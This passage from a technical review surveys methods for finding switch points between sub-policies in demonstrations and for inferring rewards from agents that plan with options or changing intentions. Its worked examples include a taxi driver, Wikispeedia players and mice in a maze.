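average log-probability of the actions, given the boundaries and codes − divergence of the predicted boundaries and codes from a prior

Unlike EM's E-step, CompILE's network only approximates the correct beliefs, so a gap usually remains between the bound and the likelihood.

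The prior makes all codes equally likely and gives segment lengths a Poisson distribution with mean 3, which penalizes both collapsed solutions. Without a correction for the end of the record, the negative log-probability of the lengths is 21 nats if a 30-step record is cut into three segments of ten steps, 45 if it is left whole and 57 if it is cut into single steps. Kipf and colleagues multiply the divergence by a factor between 0 and 1 that sets the prior's weight.

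They tested the boundaries on a simulated two-joint arm that touches three coloured balls in a set order. A hand-written program controlled the arm, so the true switches were known. The baseline, "surprisal", places boundaries at the actions that a network with memory found least likely. These are the average F1 scores over five runs, in per cent:

| Method | Segments allowed | Exact match | Within one step |
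|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 3 | 39.0 | 47.1 |
| CompILE | 3 (correct) | 74.3 | 78.9 |
| CompILE | 4 | 66.6 | 75.3 |
| CompILE | 5 | 47.3 | 65.6 |
| CompILE, given the true targets in training | 3 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

This is direct evidence that the method can recover switches, but the result depends on being given the number of segments, which an observer would rarely know. Allowing two segments too many cuts the exact score by more than a third. The last row shows that the boundaries are easy to find when the model is given the purpose of each segment.

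In a grid world where an agent picks up objects, CompILE also found the boundaries reliably, but its codes mostly stood for locations, while the agent's instructions named types of object. It therefore segmented the behaviour correctly without recovering the sub-policies in the instructions. When the agent only had to visit objects, it sometimes walked over one on its way to another, which made the true boundaries ambiguous.

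Kipf and colleagues separately tested whether the learned sub-policies were useful by giving them to a new agent that was rewarded only after finishing a whole list of pickups. This agent learned the task, but agents without the segmented sub-policies did not.

### Option-GAIL: labelling, then imitating

A policy fitted only to demonstrations can drift into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where its errors grow. Jing, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, therefore let the learner practise in the environment. Their method, Option-GAIL, takes unlabelled demonstrations and a number of sub-policies. It produces a hierarchical policy and a sub-policy label for every step of the demonstrations. Each round has four parts:

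1. The Viterbi algorithm labels the demonstrations with the most probable sub-policies under the learner's current rules.
2. The learner acts in the environment and records its own states, actions and sub-policies.
3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the learner's steps from the demonstrator's. It sees the state, the action, the current sub-policy and the previous one.
4. The learner adjusts both its high-level policy and its sub-policies by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for steps that the discriminator takes for the demonstrator's.

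The objective is to make these four-part combinations equally frequent in both sets of records. Matching only states and actions would leave several hierarchical policies equally good. Jing and colleagues prove that the frequencies of the full combinations determine the policy uniquely. But the labels on the demonstrations come from the learner's own rules, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the method recovers the demonstrator's sub-policies.

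The method assumes that every termination leads to a different sub-policy, so β and μ merge into one rule that gives the probability of the next sub-policy from the state and the current sub-policy. Jing and colleagues prove that the objective never gets worse from round to round if the labels are drawn at random from the correct beliefs. Their program instead uses the single most probable sequence, which takes less computation, and they report that it still converged.

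On a simulated walking robot, Option-GAIL got an average reward of 4,837, compared with 3,094 for Zhang and Paschalidis's EM approach and 3,688 for a version of Option-GAIL whose discriminator ignored sub-policies. On a task where the agent had to close a microwave door, Option-GAIL got 101 and the EM approach got 90, but results varied so much between trials that this difference is uncertain.

The paper gives no score for the boundaries. Its plots show the learner and the labelled demonstrations switching at similar points, but the training encourages this agreement. For the walking robot and a hopping one, the demonstrator was a policy trained without sub-policies, so there were no true switches to find.

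### How many sub-policies?

CompILE and Option-GAIL both need the number of sub-policies, K, in advance. Fox and colleagues chose K by checking how well an agent learned with the resulting sub-policies, which requires an environment and a reward. The likelihood of the training data can't be used to choose K, because a model with more sub-policies can always fit the data at least as well.

Krishnan and colleagues used held-out log-likelihood instead. They divided the demonstrations into ten parts, fitted the model to nine and measured how well it predicted the tenth, then repeated this for each part and chose the K with the highest average score. In their experiments, this score was also a good guide to performance on the task.

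Sometimes surplus sub-policies go unused. Jing and colleagues varied the number allowed for the hopping robot from two to six, and the learner used exactly three whenever at least three were available.

Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery*, let K grow during training. Their prior allows infinitely many sub-policies and assigns their selection probabilities by breaking a stick. The first sub-policy gets a random fraction v₁ of a stick of length 1, the second gets a fraction v₂ of what is left, and so on:

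wₖ = vₖ × (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₖ₋₁)

If every fraction were one half, the probabilities would be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. A few sub-policies get most of the stick, but some is always left for another. For simplicity, these probabilities don't depend on the state.

The input is a set of unlabelled demonstrations. The output is a set of sub-policies, their termination rules and an estimate of K. Training goes as follows:

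1. A recurrent network reads each record backwards, from the last step to the first. It has to cover only the present and the future, because the earlier record adds nothing once the previous sub-policy is known.
2. A second network moves forwards through the record and proposes a termination indicator and a sub-policy for each step.
3. Gradient descent improves both networks, the sub-policies and the termination rules together. The objective is a likelihood bound like CompILE's, plus a bonus for using all the sub-policies equally within each record.
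4. At regular intervals, the method works out the share of steps that each sub-policy explains best. If every share is at least δ/K, it adds a new sub-policy with random parameters.

With δ = 0.5 and four sub-policies, the method adds a fifth only if each of the four explains at least 12.5% of the steps. The idea is that a model with an underused sub-policy doesn't need another.

Step 3 includes the bonus because the model otherwise tended to use too few sub-policies. The bonus has the opposite effect to Jiang and colleagues' penalty, which favours using a few sub-policies repeatedly. In their Atari experiments, Villecroze and colleagues also guarded against collapse to a single sub-policy by restricting each one to one linear layer, so that none could reproduce a whole demonstration alone. The number of sub-policies that such a method finds therefore depends partly on how simple each one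 has to be.

The inferred number of sub-policies was tested in a task where the correct number was known. An agent sees one of n messages at the start and has to repeat it four steps later, when the message is no longer visible. This requires n sub-policies, and the growth rule should leave one spare, for a total of n + 1. The inferred number was close to n + 1 over ten runs for each n, but the results were much worse without the bonus. The task does not test the timing of switches, because the agent can keep the same sub-policy throughout.

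Villecroze and colleagues measured the score of a new agent that could use the learned sub-policies on Atari games. In all but two games, letting the number of sub-policies, K, grow did as well as the best fixed K. They did not report scores for how accurately the method found the boundaries between sub-policies.

The growth rule could also stop too early. If an agent has an emergency routine that runs 2% of the time, the method would treat that routine as a spare and stop adding sub-policies, even if others were still missing.

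### Marking decision points by novelty

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *NBDI*, look for places where an agent would benefit from choosing again. They end a sub-policy where the combination of state and action is novel, meaning rare in the demonstrations. In its simplest form, novelty is one divided by the number of times the combination occurs. If demonstrators cross a corridor square 100 times and always go right, its novelty is 1/100. If they cross a junction 100 times and take each of four exits equally often, each combination has a novelty of 1/25. Novelty is also high in rarely visited states.

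Counting doesn't work with continuous states, so Kim and colleagues train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and use its error as the measure of novelty. They mark a step as a termination point when the error exceeds a threshold they set for each environment. A second model then learns sub-policies that reproduce the demonstrated actions up to those points. On a new task, a sub-policy stops at a predicted termination point or after 30 steps, whichever comes first.

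In a simulated kitchen, the resulting agent was the only one tested that completed all four parts of the task. In a maze, it tended to choose its next sub-policy at junctions and in unfamiliar places, whereas an agent with fixed-length sub-policies did so at places unrelated to the layout. The agent did worse when trained on noisy demonstrations, reaching the goal in 28% and 22% of attempts at two levels of added noise, but the fixed-length agent never reached it at either level.

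Kim and colleagues measured reward and plotted the decision points, but did not compare them with any demonstrator's switches. Decision points and switches can differ greatly. For example, a taxi driver on the way to work passes many junctions without changing routine, but identifying decision points by novelty would include every junction where other drivers turned.

### Recent segmentation results

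Several other recent methods also look for abrupt changes. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) places a boundary in a Minecraft video where the error of a pretrained action-predicting model rises sharply. The method resembles the surprisal baseline that did poorly against CompILE, but it uses a far more capable predictor. Training on the resulting segments improved two policies by 63.7% and 52.1% on short tasks. The segments are therefore useful for training, though this does not establish that the boundaries are in the right places.

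*Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) marks a boundary wherever consecutive computer actions differ by more than a threshold, chosen to maximise boundary F1 on labelled data. The rule can split a single skill in two, because going from a click to typing looks like a large change. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026) learns variable-length segments from data without action labels. Its evidence for the boundaries is a picture of a robot arm's movement, divided where the gripper picks up a bowl and where it starts to carry the bowl away.

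*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough test. Its method needs only images and a maximum number of visual prototypes, K. It assigns each frame to one of these prototypes and penalises giving different labels to frames close together in time. It then replaces each run of identical labels with a single symbol and searches for repeated pairs of symbols. If "collect wood, build workbench" appears twice, the pair becomes a routine, which can form part of a longer one.

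Harvey and colleagues compared their method with CompILE and another method on Minecraft and a simpler two-dimensional game. They gave the other two methods the actions and the true order of the sub-tasks, which their own method worked without, and still report that theirs had the best overall results. They scored both the label at each frame and the overlap between whole segments.

The true labels in this test come from game events, such as a new item in the agent's inventory. Harvey and colleagues describe them as annotations based on knowledge of the game, not as universal truths. The Minecraft player was a trained neural network with no known sub-policies. A high score therefore shows that the segments match game events, but the network may have switched behaviour before or after those events, or may not have had separate sub-policies.

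## Inferring one goal from an agent that plans with sub-policies

The methods described so far learn how an agent acts and when it changes routine, but not what its goal is. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover the reward that explains the behaviour. Most IRL methods assume that the agent plans by comparing every available action at each step. An observer who assumes this can mistake a habit, such as the taxi driver's detour past work, for a preference.

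Suppose the driver has only two routes to the blue landmark, a direct one and one past work that takes two more moves. Each move carries a one-point penalty. IRL often treats people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose each alternative with probability proportional to exp(λ × value), where λ measures how rational they are. With λ = 0.8, a driver who compared the two routes on each trip would take the longer one 17% of the time. If entering two of the squares on the longer route carried no penalty, the routes would be equally good and the driver would take each half the time. An observer using this model would therefore multiply the odds that those squares carry no penalty by about three after each trip past work. After five trips the odds would have grown more than 200-fold, even if the driver only goes that way out of habit.

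*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a closely related mistake, in which the observer is wrong about which alternatives the person could have chosen. In the extreme case, the observer takes the person's choice to be the worst one available and shifts its estimate towards the opposite of the true reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares observers who know how a simulated person is irrational with observers who always assume Boltzmann-rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further off, and the observer concludes that the two are worth nearly the same.

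A nearly correct model of the person can still lead to the wrong reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

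### Bayesian Inverse Hierarchical RL

Cundy and Filan add the routines to the model of the agent. In their method, Bayesian Inverse Hierarchical RL (BIHRL), the agent pursues one reward throughout. Whenever an option ends, the agent picks the next one, which may be a single action, with probability

μ(o | s) = exp(λ Q(s, o)) / Σₒ′ exp(λ Q(s, o′))

Here Q(s, o) is the agent's expected reward if it starts option o in state s and then keeps choosing in the same noisy way. The longer options either follow a fixed course or are themselves Boltzmann-rational, with a higher λ. The agent is therefore better at carrying out a familiar routine than at deciding what to do next.

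Planning with sub-policies can make a detour more likely than the shortest route. Suppose a driver picks the right single move half the time. A direct route of four moves then has probability 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. A route past work takes only two decisions. If the driver picks the sub-policy "go to work" with probability 0.3 and then the move "west" with probability 0.5, that route has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

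The posterior for a reward θ has to allow for every option sequence that could have produced the path:

Pr(θ | path) ∝ Pr(θ) × Σ [ Pr(path | option sequence) × Pr(option sequence | θ) ]

Standard Bayesian IRL is the special case in which the agent has only single actions, so that only one sequence fits the path.

Cundy and Filan compute the sum by listing the sequences. For each state on the path, their procedure keeps every option sequence that could have led there, then extends each one by every option that fits the next part of the path. If the agent can make a new choice at every step, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways to cut a path of 20 moves into stretches, even before counting the different options that fit each stretch. They warn that the amount of computation generally grows exponentially. Dropping improbable sequences would reduce it, but they point out that the observer would have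 to be very confident in the model to do this safely.

### Adding up one stretch at a time

For a fixed reward and a fixed set of options, the observer can compute the same total without listing the sequences. Cundy and Filan don't give this shortcut, but it follows from their model.

Let F(j) be the probability that the agent produces the path as far as step j and finishes an option there. Let q(o, i, j) be the probability that option o, once started at step i, produces the observed stretch from i to j and stops at j. It is the product of o's probabilities of taking the observed actions, of not stopping on the way, and of stopping at the end. Then F(1) = 1, and

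F(j) = Σᵢ Σₒ F(i) × μ(o | sᵢ) × q(o, i, j)

where i runs over all the steps before j. Every option sequence that reaches j has a last option, which started at some earlier step i. The choice at i depends only on the state there, so all the sequences that reach i can share the single number F(i). At the end of the path, F is the sum that the posterior needs. For 20 moves, the observer has to consider 210 stretches for each option.

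Suppose an agent follows the path A, B, C. When it makes a choice at A or B, it chooses the observed single step with probability 0.3, "go to C" with probability 0.4, and options that don't fit the path with probability 0.3. "Go to C" always follows this path and stops at C.

- F(A) = 1
- F(B) = 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, because only a single step ends at B
- F(C) = 1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.61

The three possible sequences are "go to C" from the start (0.4), two single steps (0.09), and a single step followed by "go to C" (0.12). Their probabilities also add up to 0.61.

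To find out when the agent made a new choice, the observer needs a matching quantity that runs backwards. Let G(i) be the probability of the rest of the path if the agent chooses afresh at step i. It equals 1 at the end, and

G(i) = Σⱼ Σₒ μ(o | sᵢ) × q(o, i, j) × G(j)

where j runs over the steps after i. The probability of a new choice at step i is F(i) × G(i), divided by the total for the path. At B this is 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.61 = 0.34. Not all of it is the probability of a switch. If both single steps are the same action, such as "east", taking two of them in a row re-selects the same option, and the probability of a switch at B is only 0.12 / 0.61 = 0.20.

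These probabilities depend on the assumed reward. Under another reward, the agent might choose the single step with probability 0.6 and "go to C" with probability 0.1. The total is then 0.52, and the probability of a new choice at B is 0.81. If the observer initially considers the two rewards equally likely, seeing the path barely changes their probabilities (0.54 to 0.46), and the overall probability of a new choice at B is 0.56. An observer who is unsure of the goal can therefore be very unsure whether the agent switched.

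The record may also end while an option is still running. Cundy and Filan's published procedure counts only sequences whose last option ends with the record. Suppose the observer has seen only the move from A to B. If the observer counts only finished options, the move must have been a single step. But the agent could be halfway through "go to C". Adding that possibility gives a total of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so "go to C" is still running with probability 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57. In general, the observer adds a term for each option that could have produced the last part of the record without stopping.

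If the options' rules depend only on the current state, the step-level recursion described earlier gives the same total with less arithmetic. The stretch-by-stretch version also works for options with a time limit or a memorised route.

### What stays expensive

The shortcut takes the choice probabilities μ as given, but the observer must first compute the values Q separately for each candidate reward. The usual method is value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state until the values settle. In one experiment, Cundy and Filan found that this step took by far the most computation.

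Value iteration becomes impractical when there are too many states to list. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) uses Bayesian IRL as a comparison method on several such problems. Bayesian IRL updated a sample of states for 250,000 iterations, and increasing this to as many as a million made little difference. For a taxi problem with far fewer states, 10,000 iterations were enough.

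*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead explains suboptimal paths by modelling agents that plan only a limited amount at each step. Exact inference in this model still takes time proportional to the number of possible goals, so the paper's method considers only goals that the latest actions suggest. For example, when someone spelling a word with lettered blocks puts "i" on "n", the method proposes the goal "pink", then drops it after the person puts "t" on "p".

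If the observer doesn't know the agent's options either, it must search over sets of options, and each new set changes the values. A deterministic rule picks one action for each state, so the number of possible rules is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Cundy and Filan swap the base and the exponent when they count deterministic options. For the taxi's 500 states and six actions, the correct formula gives about 10³⁸⁹ rules. Considering only options that head for a particular place makes the search much smaller, but it can still be far too large.

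### The taxi experiments

In Cundy and Filan's taxi experiments, the observer knows everything about the reward except which squares, if any, the taxi can enter without penalty. Up to five squares may be exempt, perhaps because they have little traffic or the driver likes them. Cundy and Filan count about 6.7 million candidate rewards, which matches the number of ordered lists of up to five of the 25 squares. But order doesn't affect the reward, so only 68,406 of these candidates are distinct.

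They sampled rewards instead of computing the posterior for every candidate. The sampler starts from a random reward, proposes a similar one and solves for its values. It always moves to the new reward if that has a higher posterior probability, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the current one's. The share of time it spends at each reward approximates the posterior.

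The data were five trajectories from a simulated driver who planned with options. When BIHRL was given the options, it continued to assign high probability to the true reward as the number of trajectories grew. Standard Bayesian IRL assigned the true reward less and less probability, an error similar to mistaking a person's habit for a preference.

In a second test, BIHRL assumed only that the driver had up to three options, each leading to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. That allows 697 option sets and about 48 million combinations of reward and option set. With the driver's true λ of 0.8, BIHRL gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for standard Bayesian IRL. Cundy and Filan say the method can also infer the correct options in small environments, but the figures they report are for the reward.

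The simulated driver chose exactly as BIHRL assumes, so the results show how badly an observer can do by ignoring routines the driver really has. They do not test whether people choose this way.

### Wikispeedia

Cundy and Filan tested their method on people using Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Their model gives a player −1 for each click and +20 for reaching the target. The options lead to the articles that appear most often in players' paths, such as "United States", "Europe" and "Earth". They left out games in which the player used the back button. They also left out paths of more than 20 steps, less than 0.3% of the data, because these caused computational difficulties that the shortcut might have avoided.

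Cundy and Filan fitted the number of options and the player's rationality, λ, on half the games. The best fit had about 150 options, with λ = 0.4 for choosing among them and 3.0 for carrying them out. They find it plausible that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly.

For the other half of the paths, the model was given the first few articles and had to choose between the true target and a random article the same number of clicks away. It was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the model without options. It did about as well as a method that compares the articles' texts, but worse than the best earlier method, which used hand-built features.

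Guessing would be right half the time, so the options raise accuracy from 12 points above chance to 16. Sampling error probably doesn't explain this gain. With 5,000 test games, for example, the standard error of each accuracy would be about 0.7 points.

The options halved the negative log-likelihood of the paths but improved the prediction of targets much less. If the gain in fit were spread evenly, a path that had a probability of one in 10,000 would now have one in 100. But the prediction test compares two targets for the same path, so anything that raises the path's probability equally under both targets has no effect on the result. Much of the improvement in fit may come from learning that players pass through popular articles whatever they are looking for.

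The gain in accuracy could also come from the list of popular articles, which only the model with options has. A player who chose every click separately but liked well-connected articles would also visit "United States" often. *MixedTrails* (2016) compared statistical models of the game and found evidence that players first move to articles with many links, then choose links by similarity to the target. A fairer comparison would give the step-by-step planner a preference for popular articles and then test whether options still help.

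Bertics, Chrastil and Carlson (2026), in *Dynamic signatures of collective knowledge through navigation in a network*, tested how much of players' navigation single clicks can explain. They analysed 70,770 Wikispeedia paths and measured how soon players who had passed through the same article diverged. Players stayed together for longer than random walkers did. One simulated walker had no memory or target and chose each link from an article as often as people had. It reproduced part of the human pattern, but a significant part depended on more than one click. We would expect this if players follow routines, but also if they choose every click separately with a target in mind, because the target stays the same between clicks.

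The four-point gain is therefore modest evidence that options help predict what people are looking for. It gives no direct evidence about when players switch options, since nobody recorded which article a player was heading for at each click.

### Subgoals instead of habits

*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) explains an agent's detours as trips to intermediate goals. Its agents are warehouse workers who must collect a list of one to three items, in order, on the way to a destination. A worker switches sub-policy on reaching each item, so a proposed list determines where all the switches occur in the worker's path. The list's likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the worker's steps, each computed for the item or destination the worker should be heading for at that point.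 It is zero if the worker didn't reach the items in order.

Workers also pick up other items on their way, so passing an item is only weak evidence that it was on the list. A detour is much stronger evidence. In this model the worker loses 2 points for each step, and λ is 6. A sidestep that adds two steps to the journey is therefore about 26 billion (exp(24)) times less probable than a step along the shortest path, unless the worker wants something there.

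A destination can have several lists, and the observer doesn't know how many. Nakahashi and colleagues use a Dirichlet process, a prior that favours reusing lists. Before seeing the eighth path to a destination, the observer assigns a probability of only 0.2% to it needing a new list. The evidence from the path can easily outweigh this low prior probability if none of the existing lists explains it.

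Twenty-nine adults saw eight paths for each of 22 jobs and judged which item lists each job had. The model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.973, compared with 0.644 for a version that treated each path separately. In one job, every path made a detour to item 5 and also passed other items, and both the people and the model inferred that item 5 was the whole list. In another job, no path contained a detour, but the same items turned up too often to be a coincidence.

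The correlation measures agreement with people, not accuracy. A second experiment tested the model's usefulness with a simulated helper that fetched one of the items after watching a worker set off. With only a few earlier paths to learn from, the helper scored nearly as well as one that knew the true lists, though the simulated workers had item lists, as the model assumes.

The subgoal model would explain the taxi driver's route past work by something the driver has to do there, while BIHRL would explain it as an easy way to reach the blue landmark. Cundy and Filan draw this same contrast between tasks that have a hierarchical structure and planners who impose one as a shortcut. BIHRL also makes an option more likely when it is more efficient. In Nakahashi and colleagues' model, the probability of a subgoal list doesn't depend on how efficient it is, which they list as a limitation.

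### Later work

Several later methods avoid part of the computation. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs rewards for the individual options without solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. It uses conditions that the expert's action and termination rules must meet if small changes to them can't increase the reward.

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* approximates the sum over all the ways of carrying out a task with two plans for each goal, the best one that fits the observations and the best one overall. In the A, B, C example, keeping only the best option sequence would give 0.4 instead of 0.61. The sum by stretches doesn't apply directly, because a cook can interleave the steps of several dishes, so the next step depends on the unfinished dishes as well as the state of the kitchen.

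The framework was tested on meals with more than 1,000 possible combinations of courses. After 40% of the actions, its first guess was right 44.0% of the time, compared with 32.6% for an earlier method without probabilities. After 80% of the actions, it was right 80.3% of the time and the earlier method 91.5%. Ranking the same candidate meals by plan cost gave 91.3%, so the late errors come from the framework's probabilities, not its choice of candidates.

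*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces a fixed list of goals with short programs that can express subgoals, their order and geometric constraints. It evaluates each program by modelling how an imperfectly rational robot planner would choose tasks and movements to carry it out.

In *SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025), people demonstrating a game of capture-the-flag choose an option such as "attack" or "defend" at every step. The system records each choice, so the options don't have to be inferred. The method then learns a reward by comparing better and worse games. This works when the demonstrators cooperate and the designers have built the options in advance, but not for an observer who sees only states and actions.

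## Inferring a separate reward for each sub-policy

Cundy and Filan's taxi driver pursues the same reward in every routine. A thirsty mouse in a maze runs to the water, drinks, and then goes home or wanders off. A single reward fitted to the whole record will make both water and home attractive, but it won't explain why the mouse leaves one for the other. Several methods therefore give each stretch of behaviour its own reward, and they have to estimate the rewards and the switches together.

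### Intentions and how they change

Most of these methods share a model with three parts. First, a hidden intention zₜ determines which of K rewards the agent pursues at step t. Second, each intention k has a reward rₖ and a Boltzmann-rational policy, with πₖ(a | s) proportional to exp(λ Qₖ(s, a)). Qₖ(s, a) is the immediate reward rₖ(s, a) plus the discounted value of what follows, also measured by rₖ. Third, a rule governs how the intention changes.

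A sub-policy is the policy for one intention, and a segment is an unbroken run of one intention. In the model, the agent doesn't plan for switches between intentions. A thirsty mouse chooses its route as if it would always be thirsty, although a real mouse might prefer a route to the water that also leads towards home.

An agent with options changes from sub-policy i to a different sub-policy j with probability β(sₜ, i) × μ(j | sₜ). Like Option-GAIL, intention models merge termination and selection into one table of such probabilities, which can't show when an intention terminates and the agent picks it again.

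With three or more intentions, the table can also describe patterns that μ can't. Suppose a mouse standing in one place always switches from seeking water to going home, from going home to exploring, and from exploring back to seeking water. The options rule μ(o | s) can't produce this cycle because it depends only on the place, not on which sub-policy has just ended.

EM fits all three parts. The E-step runs the forward and backward recursions with the table in place of β and μ. The M-step refits the table from the expected counts of each change. It then solves a separate IRL problem for each intention, weighting every observed action by the probability that the intention was active at the time.

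In the earlier example of five moves (right, right, left, left, left), suppose the agent goes right for water and left for home. Summing the smoothed probabilities over the moves gives the data for fitting each reward. The water reward is fitted to 1.609 moves to the right and 0.150 to the left, and the home reward is fitted to the rest.

### From actions to rewards

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, find each reward without a search. If λ is 1, the Boltzmann formula gives

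Qₖ(s, a) − Qₖ(s, b) = log πₖ(a | s) − log πₖ(b | s)

for any two actions a and b. If we ignore the agent's position, right is better than left for the water intention by log(1.609 / 0.150) = 2.4. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q leaves the immediate reward. The equations fix only the differences between actions, so the method picks one solution by least squares. A version for unknown environments estimates the same quantities from sampled transitions.

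This solver is fast, but the rewards it infers are weak evidence about the agent's goals. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward table of this kind. Setting Qₖ(s, a) to log πₖ(a | s) and solving for the rewards gives one such table. K unrestricted rewards can therefore fit behaviour exactly as well as K unrestricted policies, so a good fit doesn't show that the agent was pursuing a goal. A reward that depends only on the agent's location, not its action, is more restrictive, because the single number for each location has to help explain the agent's choices at other locations.

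### Too many switches, or none

Some early methods put a Dirichlet process prior on the rewards, so the observer need not fix the number of rewards. Zhu and colleagues point out that such models tend to create redundant intentions and jump rapidly between them. The prior depends on how often the agent has used each intention, but not on the order. If an agent has spent 50 steps seeking water and then 50 going home, both intentions are equally likely for the next step under the prior, although the agent is in the middle of a trip home. Surana and Srivastava addressed this in 2014 with a "sticky" prior, which favours keeping the current intention. Inference in these models requires a lot of computation even when the number of states is moderate.

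Ashwood, Jha and Pillow took the opposite approach in their 2022 method, dynamic inverse reinforcement learning. The reward at each moment is a blend of a few fixed maps:

rₜ(s) = Σₖ wₖ(t) × uₖ(s)

The weights wₖ(t) drift in small random steps, so a mouse's interest in water can fade gradually while its interest in home grows, without the mouse switching at any particular moment.

A mouse whose reward is an even blend of water and home should usually head for the nearer one, whereas a mouse that switches between them will sometimes pass one on the way to the other. But an average over many trips can look the same in both cases, because if each mouse loses interest in water abruptly but at a different time, the average interest still declines smoothly.

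### A memoryless chain

Zhu and colleagues proposed hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), in which the next intention depends only on the current one. In options terms, β and μ are the same in every state.

The first test of HIQL used a simulated agent in a five-by-five grid. The agent first heads for the far corner, and each time it runs into a barrier it has a 30% chance of switching between that goal and returning to the start. If it is still going at the eighth step, it has a 50% chance of giving up. With 1,024 trajectories, HIQL predicted held-out actions almost as well as the true model, and better than the method with drifting weights. Letting the weights drift faster made little difference.

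Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function describes these changes better than a smooth one. However, HIQL also outperformed the drifting-weights method when each had only a single reward and so could not change intention, which means some of HIQL's advantage comes from its reward solver. At its best setting, the drifting-weights method recovered the policy for the far corner more accurately than HIQL did, though it did badly on the policy for giving up.

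HIQL's estimate of how often the agent had given up matched the truth at each step when averaged over all trajectories. This is encouraging, but errors in individual trajectories can cancel out, so an observer could match the average exactly and still place many switches too early or too late.

The test on real data used recordings of mice in a maze, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. The maze has 127 nodes and branches in two at each junction. Ten water-deprived mice moved freely through it in the dark for seven hours. A port at one end node gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

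On 200 trajectories from these mice, HIQL again predicted held-out behaviour better than drifting weights. Two intentions gave the best balance between fit and number of parameters, and Zhu and colleagues named them "thirsty" and "tired". The thirsty policy leads to the port and the tired policy to the entrance. A typical trajectory starts with the thirsty policy and ends with the tired one.

They also fitted two intentions to ten mice that had free access to water. The "exploring" intention was more likely to change to "tired" at the next step than to continue. In a memoryless chain, such an intention lasts less than two steps on average. The "exploring" intention may help predict the next turn, but it is hard to regard as a goal the mouse pursued.

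In another experiment, nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The rewarded side changed once a mouse was doing well. The state recorded the last three choices and their outcomes, so even a model with one intention had some memory, but models with several intentions still predicted choices substantially better. The statistical criterion supported two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because three were easier to interpret biologically. Mice were correct 86% of the time under "exploitation", compared with 64% and 56% under the other two intentions. "Exploitation" means staying after a win and changing sides after a loss, which is the best strategy in this task, so its higher accuracy is not independent evidence for the switches.

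### Switching that depends on the place

Under a memoryless chain, a thirsty mouse is as likely to lose interest in water on the way to the port as just after drinking. SWIRL, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025), makes this probability depend on the mouse's location by using Pr(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ). This is close to the options rule, where β and μ also depend on the state, but SWIRL conditions on the state the agent is leaving, while an option can stop on arrival. In SWIRL, a switch triggered by reaching the port therefore comes one step after the visit, so the visit belongs to the old segment.

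SWIRL also lets the reward depend on where the agent has just been. The port gives water only once per visit, so arriving there is worth more than staying. A reward that depends only on the current node can't represent this difference.

Ke and colleagues compared four versions, with and without each addition. The version with neither is equivalent to HIQL. They generated 200 trajectories of 500 steps each from a simulated agent that alternated between water and home in a small grid. The agent's reward for water depended on its previous position. Only the two versions with place-dependent switching recovered the segments accurately and consistently, and only the version with both additions recovered the rewards accurately. That version still gave reasonable results when they shuffled 30% of the states and actions in the training data.

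This is direct evidence that SWIRL can find switches, because the true intentions were known and Ke and colleagues scored the label at every step. But the agent followed the full model's assumptions, so the test doesn't show what happens when those assumptions are wrong.

The recordings of the water-restricted mice made up 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, about 119,000 steps in all. Earlier work, including HIQL, had used selected trajectories of only 20 steps, in which the mice behaved much more alike. Both of SWIRL's additions improved the held-out log-likelihood. With three intentions, SWIRL inferred one reward for the water port, one for the entrance ("home") and one for exploring the rest of the maze. On a scale from 0 to 1, the water reward was 1.0 for arriving at the port, 0.7 for staying there and 0.9 for leaving. This fits the 90-second wait, although the model was given no information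 about the wait or the port's location.

In Ke and colleagues' example trajectory, visits to the port consistently come at the end of a water segment under the full model. The simpler versions switch more often and include water segments in which the mouse never reaches the port. These checks make the full model's segments more believable, but they don't measure when the mouse changed its mind. A mouse might decide to go home while it is still drinking, or several junctions after it has left. Some home segments also end one node short of the entrance, which Ke and colleagues count as valid.

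### Better prediction with the same switches

In SWIRL, letting the reward depend on the last three or four positions instead of two raised the held-out log-likelihood again but hardly changed the inferred segments. The extra history helped to predict the next turn but added no new information about the switches.

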